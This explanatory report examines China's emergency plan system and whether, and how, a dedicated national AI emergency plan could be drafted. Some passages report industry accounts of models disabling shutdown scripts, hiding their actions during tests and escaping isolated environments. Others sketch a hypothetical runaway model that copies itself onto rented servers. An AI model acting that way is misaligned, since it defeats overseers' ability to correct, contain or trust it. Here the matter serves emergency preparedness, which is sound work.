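# Where a Dedicated AI Emergency Plan Would Fit in China's System of Emergency Plans

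## What is an emergency plan in China, and who has to have one?

An emergency plan (应急预案) in China sets out in advance who does what when a sudden harmful event occurs. Officials write these plans for events such as floods, epidemics, industrial accidents and power cuts. Every level of government must have them, from the State Council (the national cabinet) down to the township. Government departments at the county level and above must also have them, as must companies in some dangerous industries.

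The State Council's General Office (国务院办公厅, 2024) issued the Measures for the Management of Emergency Plans (the 2024 Measures) on 31 January 2024. Article 2 defines emergency plans as schemes that governments and their departments, grassroots organisations, enterprises, public institutions and social organisations draw up in advance so that they can respond in a lawful, quick, scientific and orderly way and minimise emergencies and the damage they cause. English translations of the term vary, and the government's website used "contingency plans" in the State Council's *China revises contingency measures for the administration of unexpected events* (2024).

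Article 2 of the Emergency Response Law (National People's Congress Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*, 2024) defines an "emergency" (突发事件) as an event that happens suddenly, causes or may cause serious harm to society, and calls for emergency measures. The law recognises four categories of emergency, which are natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and social security incidents. "Social security" here refers to crime, terrorism and unrest, not welfare. The law grades the first three categories by severity as particularly major, major, relatively large or general, while separate rules grade social security incidents.

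The National Overall Emergency Plan of February 2025 (the 2025 National Plan), as printed in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, classifies cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents as accidents, in the same category as factory accidents and oil spills at sea. The plan includes AI security in a list of things for the authorities to monitor.

Two other four-step scales are easy to confuse with the severity levels. Warnings issued before an event run from blue up to red, and response levels run from IV up to I. Under the 2025 National Plan, the first estimate of an event's severity determines who is in charge. In principle, the province commands for events in the top two grades, the city for relatively large events and the county for general ones. CGTN's *China's 4-tier emergency response system* (2025), an English explainer from the state broadcaster, instead treats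 the response level as the deciding factor.

### The law, the measures and the overall plan

Three texts govern the system, and their legal rank differs a good deal.

The Emergency Response Law ranks highest among the rules on emergency plans. The legislature passed it in 2007 and revised it on 28 June 2024, with effect from 1 November 2024. Under Article 26, the State Council draws up the national overall plan and organises the drafting of national special plans. Its departments write departmental plans and file them with the State Council, and local governments and their departments write their own. Article 28 lists what a plan must contain, including the command structure, warning arrangements, handling procedures, supplies and recovery. It leaves the procedure for making plans to the State Council.

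More specific laws take precedence over even this law. During the revision, the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee described it as the basic, general law on emergencies and applied the usual rule that a special law prevails over a general one. The committee was mainly concerned about overlap with the law on infectious diseases, which now takes precedence wherever it has its own rule. The committee's 2023 report appears in the official gazette with Tang Yijun's speech introducing the revision (唐一军, 2021), *关于修订《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》的说明*.

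The 2024 Measures set out the procedure. They bind the government bodies that write plans, but under Article 41 any law, regulation or rule that provides otherwise prevails. "Rules" (规章) include those of a single ministry, so a ministry can depart from the Measures by making a rule for its own sector. The General Office issued the Measures as an attachment to a notice, with the State Council's consent. Shaanxi's provincial government office (陕西省人民政府办公厅, 2024) labelled its local counterpart an "administrative normative document" (行政规范性文件), a class of official document below formal legislation. The national Measures carry no such label, but their form and Article 41 suggest that they belong to the same class.

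The third text, the 2025 National Plan, is not legislation either. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued it jointly under the official English title "National Overall Plan for Rapid Response to Public Emergencies" (State Council, 2025, gazette contents page). It applies directly to how the central leadership handles particularly major emergencies and serves as guidance for everything below that. Its joint authorship probably gives it more weight with officials than its legal form suggests. The plan makes local Party and government leaders accountable for emergency response and provides for action against those who fail to write or revise plans as required or to hold regular exercises.

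Plans also have legal force. Article 72 of the Emergency Response Law requires the government in charge of an emergency to act in accordance with laws, regulations, rules and emergency plans. Once an emergency begins, officials therefore have a legal duty to follow a plan that a department drafted in advance.

### The types of plan

Article 7 of the 2024 Measures divides emergency plans into those written by governments and their departments and those written by "units" (单位, companies and institutions) and grassroots bodies. The first group has three main types.

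An overall plan (总体应急预案) is a government's general arrangement for emergencies of all kinds, from prevention to rebuilding. Chongqing, a municipality with the rank of a province, adopted a new one in June 2026, and Ifeng Chongqing's *《重庆市突发事件总体应急预案》出台* (凤凰网重庆, 2026) carries its text. Its definition of an emergency follows the national plan's almost word for word, but its examples are more local, such as runs of hot, dry days under natural disasters and high-rise fires under accidents. The city's Party secretary and mayor head the emergency command.

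A special plan (专项应急预案) is a government's plan for one or several types of emergency, or for a major protective task, where the work involves several departments. Huanqiu's *国务院办公厅印发《国家大面积停电事件应急预案》* (环球网) summarised one example, the national plan for large-scale power cuts that replaced a 2005 version. The plan allowed for a national command of 27 bodies, including the economic planning commission, the Party's propaganda department and the police ministry. The National Energy Administration was to guide and coordinate the work. Local governments and power companies were to form their own commands, and the companies would act under the government's direction. The plan graded power cuts by the load lost from the grid and the number of users without electricity.

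A departmental plan (部门应急预案) is a narrower plan that one department writes for emergencies in its own sector or for its share of a protective task. In July 2025 the Ministry of Civil Affairs released a plan for elderly care facilities that covers the homes and the civil affairs offices that supervise them, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens elderly care safety with new emergency response plan* (2025). Xinhua did not call it a departmental plan, but it fits the definition.

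A company's plan (an enterprise plan) belongs to the second family. Under Article 16 of the Measures, it focuses on who is responsible for responding, how the company monitors hazards, how it reports, what measures it takes, how it evacuates people and what resources it can call on. A mine's plan for an underground collapse would be a typical example. Large corporate groups may build a system of plans, while a business with a single, minor hazard may write a simplified one. Village and neighbourhood plans are meant to be shorter still and to focus on getting people out of danger.

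| Type of plan | Who writes it | What it covers | Whom it directs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan | The government's emergency management department | All kinds of emergency, before, during and after | The government's departments and the governments below it |
| Special plan | The lead department (牵头部门), the one responsible for that type of emergency | One or several types of emergency, or a major protective task | Several departments at once |
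| Departmental plan | A single department | Emergencies in that department's sector | The department and the sector it oversees |
| Enterprise plan | The company | Hazards in the company's own operations | Its managers and staff |
| Village or neighbourhood plan | The village or residents' committee | Local danger points, warnings and evacuation | Residents and the people responsible for moving them |

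Besides these types of plan, departments and companies can write working handbooks with procedures, equipment lists and telephone numbers. Under Article 14, national departments and very large cities can also write catastrophe plans (巨灾应急预案). An official explained in a published interview about the new Measures, the Ministry of Emergency Management's *文字解读《突发事件应急预案管理办法》* (应急管理部, 2024), that these plans are for extreme events of low probability and high risk.

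Three central bodies matter most for emergencies that involve digital technology. The Ministry of Emergency Management (MEM) guides the overall plan system and checks that plans fit together. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and serves as the office of a Party commission, coordinates the handling of cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees telecoms and industry and shares responsibility for keeping emergency communications running.

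### Which companies must have a plan

Article 7 of the Measures classifies the plans that companies write, but it does not require every company to write one. The Emergency Response Law imposes that duty on two groups. Article 36 covers mines, metal smelters, construction firms and businesses that make, sell, move, store or use dangerous materials such as explosives, hazardous chemicals and radioactive substances. Article 37 covers operators of public transport, public venues and other crowded places. AI developers as such are in neither group, so any duty on them to have a plan must come from other legislation.

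Article 35 applies more broadly, to every unit in the country. Each must have a safety management system, assess its hazards regularly, correct any dangers it finds, and report possible emergencies to the local government or the relevant department as the rules require. These duties don't include writing an emergency plan, but a company that fulfilled them would have much of what it needed to write one.

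The law's penalties for companies depend mostly on whether their failures lead to an emergency. If a company neglects required precautions and a relatively large or worse emergency results, Article 96 allows the authorities to halt its business, suspend or revoke its licences, and fine it between 50,000 and 200,000 yuan, or up to 1 million yuan in especially serious cases. If another law sets a heavier penalty for the same conduct, that penalty applies. Losing a licence would harm a large technology company far more than a fine of this size.

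### Principles at the top, procedures at the bottom

Article 10 of the 2024 Measures sets different contents for plans at different levels of government, even when the plans share a name. National special and departmental plans focus on principles, the command mechanism, the standards for grading events and warnings, response levels, reporting requirements and support. They mainly regulate what national bodies do. For example, the natural disaster relief plan that the State Council reissued in February 2024 applies to relief work at the national level.

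Provincial plans give more detail on response actions, teams and supplies, and set out the duties of cities and counties. City and county plans specify how to control a risk, whom to inform, how people can rescue themselves and each other, and how to secure the site. Township plans cover passing on warnings, dividing up tasks, and moving and housing people.

Xi'an, the capital of Shaanxi province, for example, revised its overall plan in June 2026 (Miao Yumeng 苗雨蒙, 2026, *《西安市突发事件总体应急预案》修订印发*). Under the new version, the city's Party committee and government start a Level I response, the commander-in-chief of the city's emergency command starts Level II, a deputy commander starts Level III, and the office of the specialised command for that type of emergency starts Level IV. Counties and districts generally use three levels, and townships and villages generally use none. The city also has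 54 special plans, up from 47, and 11 of them deal only with support such as communications, transport and energy.

The 2025 National Plan has no equivalent list. It establishes four national response levels but leaves the conditions and procedure for starting each one to the national special and departmental plans, so a type of emergency that none of those plans covers has no defined trigger for a national response. The central leadership could still act, since the National Plan allows it to set up a new command body when necessary, but it would have to improvise what a special plan is supposed to settle beforehand.

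### Why the older texts were out of date

The 2013 version of the Measures and the 2005 overall plan both predate MEM. In 2018 the Party leadership reorganised emergency management and moved the task of guiding the plan system from the State Council's General Office to the new ministry, as MEM explained in its interview, so the rules no longer matched the institutions. MEM's note on the draft Measures, *《突发事件应急预案管理办法》修订说明* (应急管理部), also lists weak links between plans, some plans that were too general or impractical to use, and poor updating. The ministry had reviewed the system in light of Covid-19 and the Zhengzhou rainstorm disaster of July 2021. The new Measures also gave the Party a formal role, with Party committees now approving overall plans alongside governments. The 2025 announcement repeals the 2005 plan without giving reasons. When Anhui province replaced its own 2005 plan, it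 cited new demands from the Party leadership, reorganised institutions and a text that had proved hard to apply, according to the Xuancheng development and reform commission's *【文字解读】《安徽省突发事件总体应急预案》解读* (宣城市发改委, 2020). The national reasons were probably similar.

The Emergency Response Law had a similar problem. In December 2021, Tang, then justice minister, gave the legislature six reasons for revising it. The first was that its leadership arrangements no longer suited the reorganised institutions. The others concerned the flow of information, supplies, the state's capacity to respond, the role of volunteers and other social groups, and the protection of people's rights during an emergency.

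Local governments are still updating their plans. In June 2026, Chongqing replaced an overall plan that dated from 2007. The same month, the State Council released a programme to modernise the emergency system between 2026 and 2030, including by strengthening command mechanisms and improving local capacity, according to Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026). The programme's stated tasks are workplace safety and disaster prevention and relief.

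## Does China already have an emergency plan for AI?

As of early December 2026, China has no known published national emergency plan devoted to AI. The 2025 National Plan mentions AI once. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, has issued a non-binding guide to emergency response for generative AI services (the TC260 Guide). Leaders and ministries have called several times for an AI emergency response system. Even so, some English-language writers say China has an AI crisis plan, partly because of how they read the 2025 National Plan.

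### AI in the 2025 National Plan

The 2025 National Plan mentions AI only in section 3.2.1, on monitoring. The section directs local authorities and government departments to strengthen "comprehensive monitoring" (综合监测) of 22 things. The list begins with weather, hydrology and earthquakes, goes on to include hazardous sites, traffic, the movement of people, infectious diseases, plant pests and unusual financial activity, and ends with network data security and AI security (人工智能安全). Officials must look for early signs of an emergency, share what they find, and propose warnings and countermeasures.

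This is a duty, since the plan uses 应当, the usual word for an obligation in Chinese official texts. For AI, though, the duty is vague, because the plan does not define AI security, choose a department to monitor it or set a threshold for a warning. It leaves all warning standards to the State Council or a department that the State Council picks. The duty also falls on officials, not developers, so section 3.2.1 does not specify what a company should measure or report.

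Section 1.3 of the plan, which lists the types of emergency, does not mention AI. Its list of accidents includes cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents, along with nuclear accidents and fires. That list opens with "mainly includes" (主要包括) and ends with "and so on" (等), so the types are examples, and the plan still covers an AI incident that meets its general definition of an emergency. But AI lacks the arrangements that normally come with a named type, above all an official standard for grading severity, on which reporting and command depend. The TC260 Guide suggests four severity levels but is not binding.

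Section 2.1 divides emergencies among central bodies and has no entry for AI either. CAC handles the three digital types, and other bodies handle public health, crime and unrest, pollution, workplace accidents and natural disasters. An AI incident would therefore go to whichever body handles the kind of harm it causes. The table below uses the plan's wording to assign some possible events to these bodies. The assignments are inferences, since the plan gives no AI examples.

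| Possible event | Likely type under section 1.3 | Central body under section 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into outside computer systems | Cybersecurity incident | CAC |
| A chatbot leaks personal data on a large scale | Network data security incident | CAC |
| Factory robots fail together and injure workers | Workplace accident | MEM |
| Someone releases a pathogen designed with AI help | Infectious disease outbreak, or terrorism | National Health Commission, or Ministry of Public Security |
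| Trading agents set off a market panic | Financial emergency, in the "social security" category | Ministry of Public Security on paper, probably financial regulators in practice |
| A model copies itself beyond its developer's control but has done no visible harm yet | No clear fit | Unclear, though CAC is the likeliest |

Most of these events would fall under an existing plan, though in the case of a pathogen or a market panic, two bodies could be unsure which of them should lead. The runaway model is harder to match to a plan, because the harm might come later and in several sectors at once.

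Some of the plan's general provisions would help in an AI emergency. The plan tells officials to raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are unlikely but high-risk. They must also report at once anything that could grow into a major emergency, whatever its current grade. The organisation where an emergency starts must act immediately to contain it and report truthfully, and this duty would apply to an AI company. So China could already respond to an AI emergency, but officials would have to work out during the event who leads, which experts to call and what to order the developer to do.

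Xinhua presented the public text as the plan's "main contents" (主要内容), so the full document may contain more on AI than the public has seen.

### Does that amount to an AI crisis plan?

*China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), published in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, makes the boldest claim, describing China as the only country with a national-level plan for responding to an AI crisis. As evidence, it says that the 2025 National Plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks as a potential national disaster. It also cites national guidelines with severity levels and a four-phase response process, a description that matches the TC260 Guide.

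The Chinese wording does not support the first point. AI security and earthquakes appear together in a list of things to monitor, which also includes grassland and traffic conditions. Section 1.3 includes earthquakes and cybersecurity incidents as types of emergency, but not AI. The second point is accurate, but a non-binding guide for companies has no authority over ministries.

The public text of China's 2025 National Plan also contains none of the AI measures that an article in The Strategist recommends for an Australian plan. The article calls for an explicit AI category and for decision procedures that officials and companies agree in advance. It also calls for clarity about who can authorise steps such as restricting access to a model, rolling back a service or isolating affected systems, and for the government to build relationships with developers and data centre operators before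 a crisis.

The main risk the article identifies for Australia is that officials would fall back on arrangements for cyber incidents, which Australia defines as events affecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon need not affect any of these. China may have a similar problem, because CAC's three incident types are the nearest fit for many AI incidents. It would be safer to claim only that China put AI security into its top-level emergency plan early, perhaps before any other country. The case for an Australian plan doesn't depend on a stronger claim.

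Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, draw a different conclusion from the same passage. They write that the plan put AI security incidents on a list of areas requiring "mass monitoring and prevention", and infer from this that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. They use "catastrophe" to mean an event on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

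Their translation of the passage is inaccurate in two places. It applies "mass monitoring and prevention" to the list, but the original applies "comprehensive monitoring". "Mass monitoring and prevention" translates 群测群防, a phrase familiar from landslide prevention, where residents watch for danger and report it. That phrase comes after the list, in a clause about combining professional monitoring with this kind of public vigilance. The list also has "AI security", not "AI security incidents".

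The inference is weak even with a better translation. Earthquakes can kill thousands of people, but plant pests and traffic conditions usually don't, so being on the list reveals little about how much harm the drafters had in mind. Zhang and colleagues have better evidence in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. They also don't claim that China already has an AI plan. They describe its preparedness mechanisms as underdeveloped and find that current rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They therefore propose that regulators require frontier safety policies, in which developers commit in advance to safeguards if a model reaches specified dangerous capabilities.

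### Calls from leaders and ministries

In April 2025, two months after the National Plan came out, Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, that China should "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI, in the translation that Zhang and colleagues quote. Ministries take such a speech as a statement of what the leadership wants, though it is not law. Xi would have had less reason to ask for an AI emergency response system if the National Plan had already supplied one.

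The State Council's white paper on national security followed in May. It set out the aim of "agile governance, tiered management, and rapid, effective response" for new technologies with security implications, including AI. White papers explain policy and impose no duties. This one's wording is general enough to fit almost any arrangement, from a full special plan to a faster reporting line.

Despite its English name, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the Foreign Ministry published in July 2025, is a diplomatic proposal and not an emergency plan (应急预案). It does not bind Chinese ministries or foreign governments. The Action Plan renewed a call for "a widely recognized safety governance framework", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that campaigns against the development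 of superintelligence.)

Xi raised the subject again at the same conference on 17 July 2026. MIRI quotes him calling for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, so that AI is "always under human control". He was speaking about global governance, so the remark was partly for a foreign audience. But the list resembles the one he gave the Politburo fifteen months earlier, and he still presented these systems as something to create.

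In May 2026 CAC and other bodies published joint guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the guidelines require developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. They also name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. These requirements concern product design and, as reported, do not specify which department takes command if the safeguards fail.

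The strongest legal text in this group is the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature revised in October 2025 to add language on AI risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight. But Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China #23* that the revision created no new binding obligations for AI developers and served mainly as a policy signal.

Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, made the most detailed recent proposal in a magazine that CAC publishes. His ministry handles intelligence and counter-espionage. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks set up soon. It would involve closer coordination among departments, stronger security reviews, a supervision platform for monitoring and early warning, and specific laws on AI research, development and use.

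Chen's article is not binding, and China Daily's account of it does not mention an emergency plan. The supervision platform would be useful before an emergency, but the account does not cover command or rescue once one begins. Most of his examples involve hostile people using AI: rumour campaigns, automated searches for software flaws, and foreign agencies collecting sensitive data. AsiaOne adds that he singled out advanced American models as a danger to China's critical information infrastructure. A system that his ministry shaped might therefore focus on foreign threats and give less attention to a Chinese developer losing control of its own model.

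*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. Such a channel needs an office in Beijing with the authority to answer it and to pass warnings to the right ministries. A special plan would be a natural place to assign that job.

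In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some readers may take this as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. The article did not call for slower development, but it makes it harder to argue that extreme AI risks are absent from official discussion in China, whether or not the 2025 National Plan was written with them in mind.

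### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under CAC's guidance. All three are advisory, but they show better than the National Plan does what kinds of AI emergency Chinese technical experts expect.

The committee released version 1.0 of the AI security governance framework in Guangzhou on 9 September 2024, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). This version already included a loss-of-control scenario. According to AsiaOne's summary, the drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

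Version 2.0, in September 2025, added the possibility that a sudden leap in intelligence could precede such events, and made "preventing loss of control" part of a governance principle. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes two other additions that bear on emergencies. TC260 warned that extremist groups could use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker is an emergency measure built into a machine, but someone still has to decide when a developer must use it and who can give the order.

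Version 3.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national Cybersecurity Week. TC260 compiled it with research institutes and companies, including a technical centre that belongs to CAC, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new version gives AI agents and robots their own risk categories. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid what they had done during tests, or broke out of isolated environments and into real outside systems. It also warns that an agent with a legitimate task could start a cyberattack by itself and, in serious cases, cause widespread cybersecurity incidents without warning. Since TC260 treats these as cybersecurity incidents, CAC would already be responsible for them under the National Plan.

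Principle 1.5 of the new version calls for legal, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems that keep AI under human control. The wording closely follows Xi's July speech. Elsewhere, TC260 recommends research into guidelines that countries or experts could agree on for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. This direct reference to AI catastrophe in an official document supports the inference by Zhang and colleagues more strongly than anything in the 2025 National Plan.

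Companies would do much of the practical work. According to the state broadcaster's summary, 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), they would improve their internal rules and emergency procedures so that they can find, locate and deal with problems, while government departments concentrate on rules, standards, monitoring and evaluation. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at CAC's technical centre, said that China still lacked adequate routine testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Monitoring AI security under section 3.2.1 would presumably require such tests.

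The Framework could still affect companies as a rule would. Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory law but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. TC260 also turns its frameworks into standards quickly. Sheehan and Singer point out that it published a draft list of AI safety standards four months after version 1.0 and, ten days after version 2.0, invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading AI risks.

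In its standards, TC260 can recommend how a company should respond to an incident, but it cannot appoint a national commander or assign duties to ministries, as a government emergency plan can. More standards could leave companies much better prepared without any progress toward a government plan.

### No known plan by December 2026

As of early December 2026, China was not known to have officially announced a national AI emergency plan, published a draft of one, or committed to writing one as part of its current revision of national plans. The State Council's programme for modernising the emergency system between 2026 and 2030 focuses on workplace safety and natural disasters, and does not suggest that an AI plan is coming.

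It is hard to prove that China has no emergency plan for AI. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that follows Chinese AI policy closely, would probably report such a plan. The headlines in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter from May to late October 2026 cover Framework 3.0, export controls, talks with the United States and experts' drafts of an AI law, but no emergency plan. These headlines are weak evidence, because a ministry could post a departmental plan on its website without attracting much notice, and the government could have an internal plan that it does not publish.

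The September 2026 statements are better evidence that China had no full plan. TC260, which works under CAC, recommended building an emergency response system for AI, and the Minister of State Security asked for a risk control system to be created quickly. These requests would have been odd if a full plan already existed, even a secret one, because CAC and the ministry would almost certainly have known about it.

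New legislation may come before a dedicated emergency plan. A senior Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to AsiaOne. So far, however, the legislature has preferred to add AI provisions to existing laws rather than pass a separate AI law, as Concordia AI observed of the Cybersecurity Law. Officials could likewise add AI to an existing emergency plan.

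## How is a national plan drafted, approved and published?

A national plan is first listed in a work programme. The 2024 Measures then require preparatory studies, consultation, a review, and an approval procedure that depends on the type of plan. The finished plan is published unless the government keeps it secret. The Measures do not mention AI as a hazard, so what an AI plan would need at each step must be inferred from the rules for emergencies in general.

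### The national work programme

Under Article 18, MEM and the relevant departments compile a programme of plans to write or revise, and carry it out once the State Council approves it. They are supposed to adjust the programme to fit the country's development plans and practical experience of emergencies, so an AI plan could be added partway through a cycle, for instance after a serious incident.

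A new round began in 2026. Shanghai's Emergency Management Bureau (上海市应急管理局, 2026) told city departments on 9 March that a new national programme for drafting and revising plans was fully under way. No public text of that programme is known, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes AI. The Shanghai notice doesn't mention AI, but this is weak evidence that the programme omits it, because the notice mostly concerns existing city plans that are more than two years old.

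Some departments have announced their own revisions. 黄 (2026) reported in *中国地震局:2026年将重点聚焦防震减灾规划编制等* that the China Earthquake Administration would in 2026 revise the earthquake plans of seismological departments at every level. Unlike those officials, the drafters of an AI plan would have no existing plan to work from.

Article 18 also lets departments make drafting programmes for their own sectors. They only have to send MEM a copy, so a ministry such as MIIT could begin work on a departmental plan for AI without asking the State Council to approve the project first.

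The Measures set no deadline for drafting or approval. Shanghai gave its departments about nine months to assess and revise the city's special plans. A first national plan for an unfamiliar hazard would probably take longer, especially if ministries disagreed about who should lead.

### The drafters

Under Article 19, the lead department drafts a special plan, but no department leads on AI emergencies yet, so one would have to be chosen before drafting could start. The State Council could choose it when approving the work programme, although the Measures do not require the programme to settle which department leads.

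The drafting department can then set up a working group led by one of its senior officials. Under Article 20, the group should include staff from other departments and organisations, relevant experts, and people with experience of handling emergencies. A group drafting an AI plan would need engineers who have shut down a faulty service or traced an intrusion, many of whom work for developers and cloud companies. It would also need health officials and police, who would respond if someone used a model to make a weapon.

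Developers know the most about how their models fail, but they have an interest in keeping their duties light. The Measures have no rule on conflicts of interest in working groups, so a careful drafting department would want some members who test AI systems professionally and don't depend on developers for their income.

### Risks, resources and past cases

Article 21 requires drafters to carry out a risk assessment, a resource survey and a case analysis before they write the plan. A MEM official said in the ministry's 2024 interview that the detailed requirements for this work were meant to help fix the problem of plans that were hard to use in practice.

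In the risk assessment, drafters identify what could go wrong, what further emergencies could follow, and how far the harm could spread. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework would give them an initial list of risks, but they would then have to work out how each one could affect other sectors. An attack by an AI agent might begin on one company's servers and then stop a hospital's records system or a city's payments.

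If hospitals, banks and government offices rely on the same AI model, an order to switch it off could itself cause an emergency. The risk assessment would need to cover this risk, so that officials know before a crisis which services can do without the model and for how long.

The assessment should also help define the severity levels. Under Article 10 of the Measures, national special and departmental plans should contain grading standards, but Article 3 of the Emergency Response Law allows only the State Council, or a department it chooses, to set them. The State Council could set the AI thresholds by approving a special plan that contains them. A ministry writing a departmental plan would probably need the State Council's authorisation to set them.

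The resource survey covers rescue teams, equipment, sites, resources that could be converted to emergency use, help available from partner regions, and the backup arrangements of important infrastructure. For AI, the equivalent list would probably include:

- computing providers that can cut off a customer, preserve evidence or lend capacity for an investigation
- technical teams that can isolate systems, trace an agent's actions and restore services
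- independent evaluators who can quickly test whether a model is dangerous or whether a repair works
- older models, simpler software or human staff that can take over if a service goes down.

Evaluators may be the scarcest of these, given the gaps in routine testing that an official at CAC's technical centre has described. A plan that relied on emergency testing would first need people and laboratories to do it.

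If necessary, drafters can ask companies and residents what resources they hold. The 2025 National Plan also allows the authorities to requisition property as emergency supplies, in accordance with the law and with compensation. It does not specify whether this covers computing capacity. An AI plan that depended on private data centres would need to clarify this.

Case analysis means reviewing typical emergencies to see how they developed, what harm they did and how people responded. Chinese planners can do this for floods and factory explosions. For AI they would have smaller incidents to study, such as those cited in Framework 3.0. Planners could learn from these how a failure starts and how long people take to notice it, but not how a national response would cope with a much larger failure. Article 21 lets drafters construct scenarios where necessary, and a newer national standard explains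 how.

### How to build a scenario when cases are few

The standard is GB/T 46791-2025, *应急预案情景构建方法* ("Approaches to scenario construction for emergency plans"), which came into force on 1 July 2026. MEM proposed it. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so departments are free to use another method. It is written for government bodies, though companies can use it too. According to its introduction, emergency plans are commonly of poor quality and neither specific nor practical enough.

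The standard defines a scenario as a systematic account of how a risk develops and what damage it does. Drafters choose and develop scenarios, work out the tasks that each one creates, and compare the capabilities those tasks need with existing ones. They then use the results to assess current plans and to revise them or write new ones.

Under the standard, a good scenario is plausible or typical, has serious consequences, needs several organisations to respond, and tests as many response tasks as possible. A scenario in which a model escapes from a test environment, attacks outside systems and copies itself onto rented servers would meet most of these conditions. It would involve the developer, cloud companies, CAC and the police, and probably other governments.

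Drafters can choose scenarios by looking at past events, risk trends and expert opinion, or by using a risk matrix with five levels of likelihood and five of severity. The matrix works badly for rare AI disasters. It places an event of the highest severity in the top of four risk categories if its likelihood is medium, in the second if it is low, and in the third if it is very low. With so little history, reasonable experts could put a runaway model in any of these three categories. Drafters who used the matrix alone might leave this scenario out, even though improvising is most dangerous in extreme events.

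After choosing a scenario, drafters describe its background and assumptions, then trace it through a hidden early stage, outbreak, continuation and decline. They identify causes, turning points and anything that makes the event worse. In the example, the turning points might be the model's first connection to an outside server, its first successful copy, and the moment when its developer can no longer list every copy. Each would be a natural point to send a report or raise the response level.

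An annex to the standard offers several ways to estimate what happens when records are thin:

| Method in the annex | Possible use for AI (inferred) |
|---|---|
| Use statistics from many cases of the same kind | Estimate the cost of data leaks from chatbots |
| Take a similar case and adjust it for different conditions | Start from a fast-spreading computer virus, then allow for an agent that changes tactics when defenders block it |
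| Reason from a different kind of event, allowing for its strength and setting | Use a large power cut to estimate the effects of losing a widely used model |
| Run a computer simulation | Model how an agent could spread through a network |
| Investigate on site or run a physical trial | Test in an isolated data centre whether staff can find and stop every copy |
| Have experts reason from similar cases in China and abroad | Work out how a loss of control might unfold |

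The annex recommends expert reasoning for events that are very rare or have no statistical pattern, so drafters would probably use it for the worst AI scenarios. It is also the easiest method to get wrong, because experts can agree on a detailed story without good reason to think events would go that way. The standard has no instruction to record how confident the experts are or where they disagree. Drafters could record both anyway, and could write more than one version of the scenario when a disagreement would change the response.

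The standard's sample forms also fit physical disasters better than digital ones. The one-page scenario summary has spaces for casualties, damaged infrastructure, evacuees, pollution and recovery time, but none for the AI model involved, the systems it can reach or the number of copies. Drafters can add these details because the standard's list of background information is open-ended.

The later steps need less adapting. For each task, drafters name the main department and the supporting ones, draw the procedure as a flow chart, list the resources needed and available, and explain what happens to the rest of the response if the task fails. One task might be to cancel the passwords and access keys that an escaped agent uses. If nobody does, the agent can re-enter systems that engineers have just cleaned. The plan would therefore need to identify who can cancel the keys at night and who takes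 over if that person is unavailable.

Drafters then compare required and existing capabilities under six headings, from organisation and staff to plans and training. If they find a gap, they give a department a deadline to close it.

Finally, they check whether the plans are coherent. Two of the standard's tests matter especially for AI. The first is whether procedures are fast enough for the event. If a model can copy itself in an hour, a shutdown order that takes a day to approve would come too late. The second is whether a task can continue when normal services fail. Responders may need telephones, printed instructions and software that do not depend on the model or network they are trying to shut down.

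### Consultation and review

Article 22 requires government drafters to consult widely and have experts examine the draft. If the draft affects the duties of other organisations, the drafters must ask those organisations in writing for their opinions. This wording seems to cover companies, so developers and cloud providers could expect a written request for comments if an AI plan gave them tasks. The drafters need to consult the public only if they find it necessary.

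The draft must also fit with related emergency plans and with plans for national defence mobilisation. In a crisis that was partly a foreign attack, both kinds of plan might require the same data centres, telecoms engineers and security specialists. An AI plan would need to specify beforehand who gets them first.

The drafters then submit the text with an explanatory note and an account of the consultation. Under Article 24, reviewers check whether the plan:

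- complies with laws, regulations, rules and standards
- follows higher-level plans and fits with related ones
- has a clear structure and complete contents
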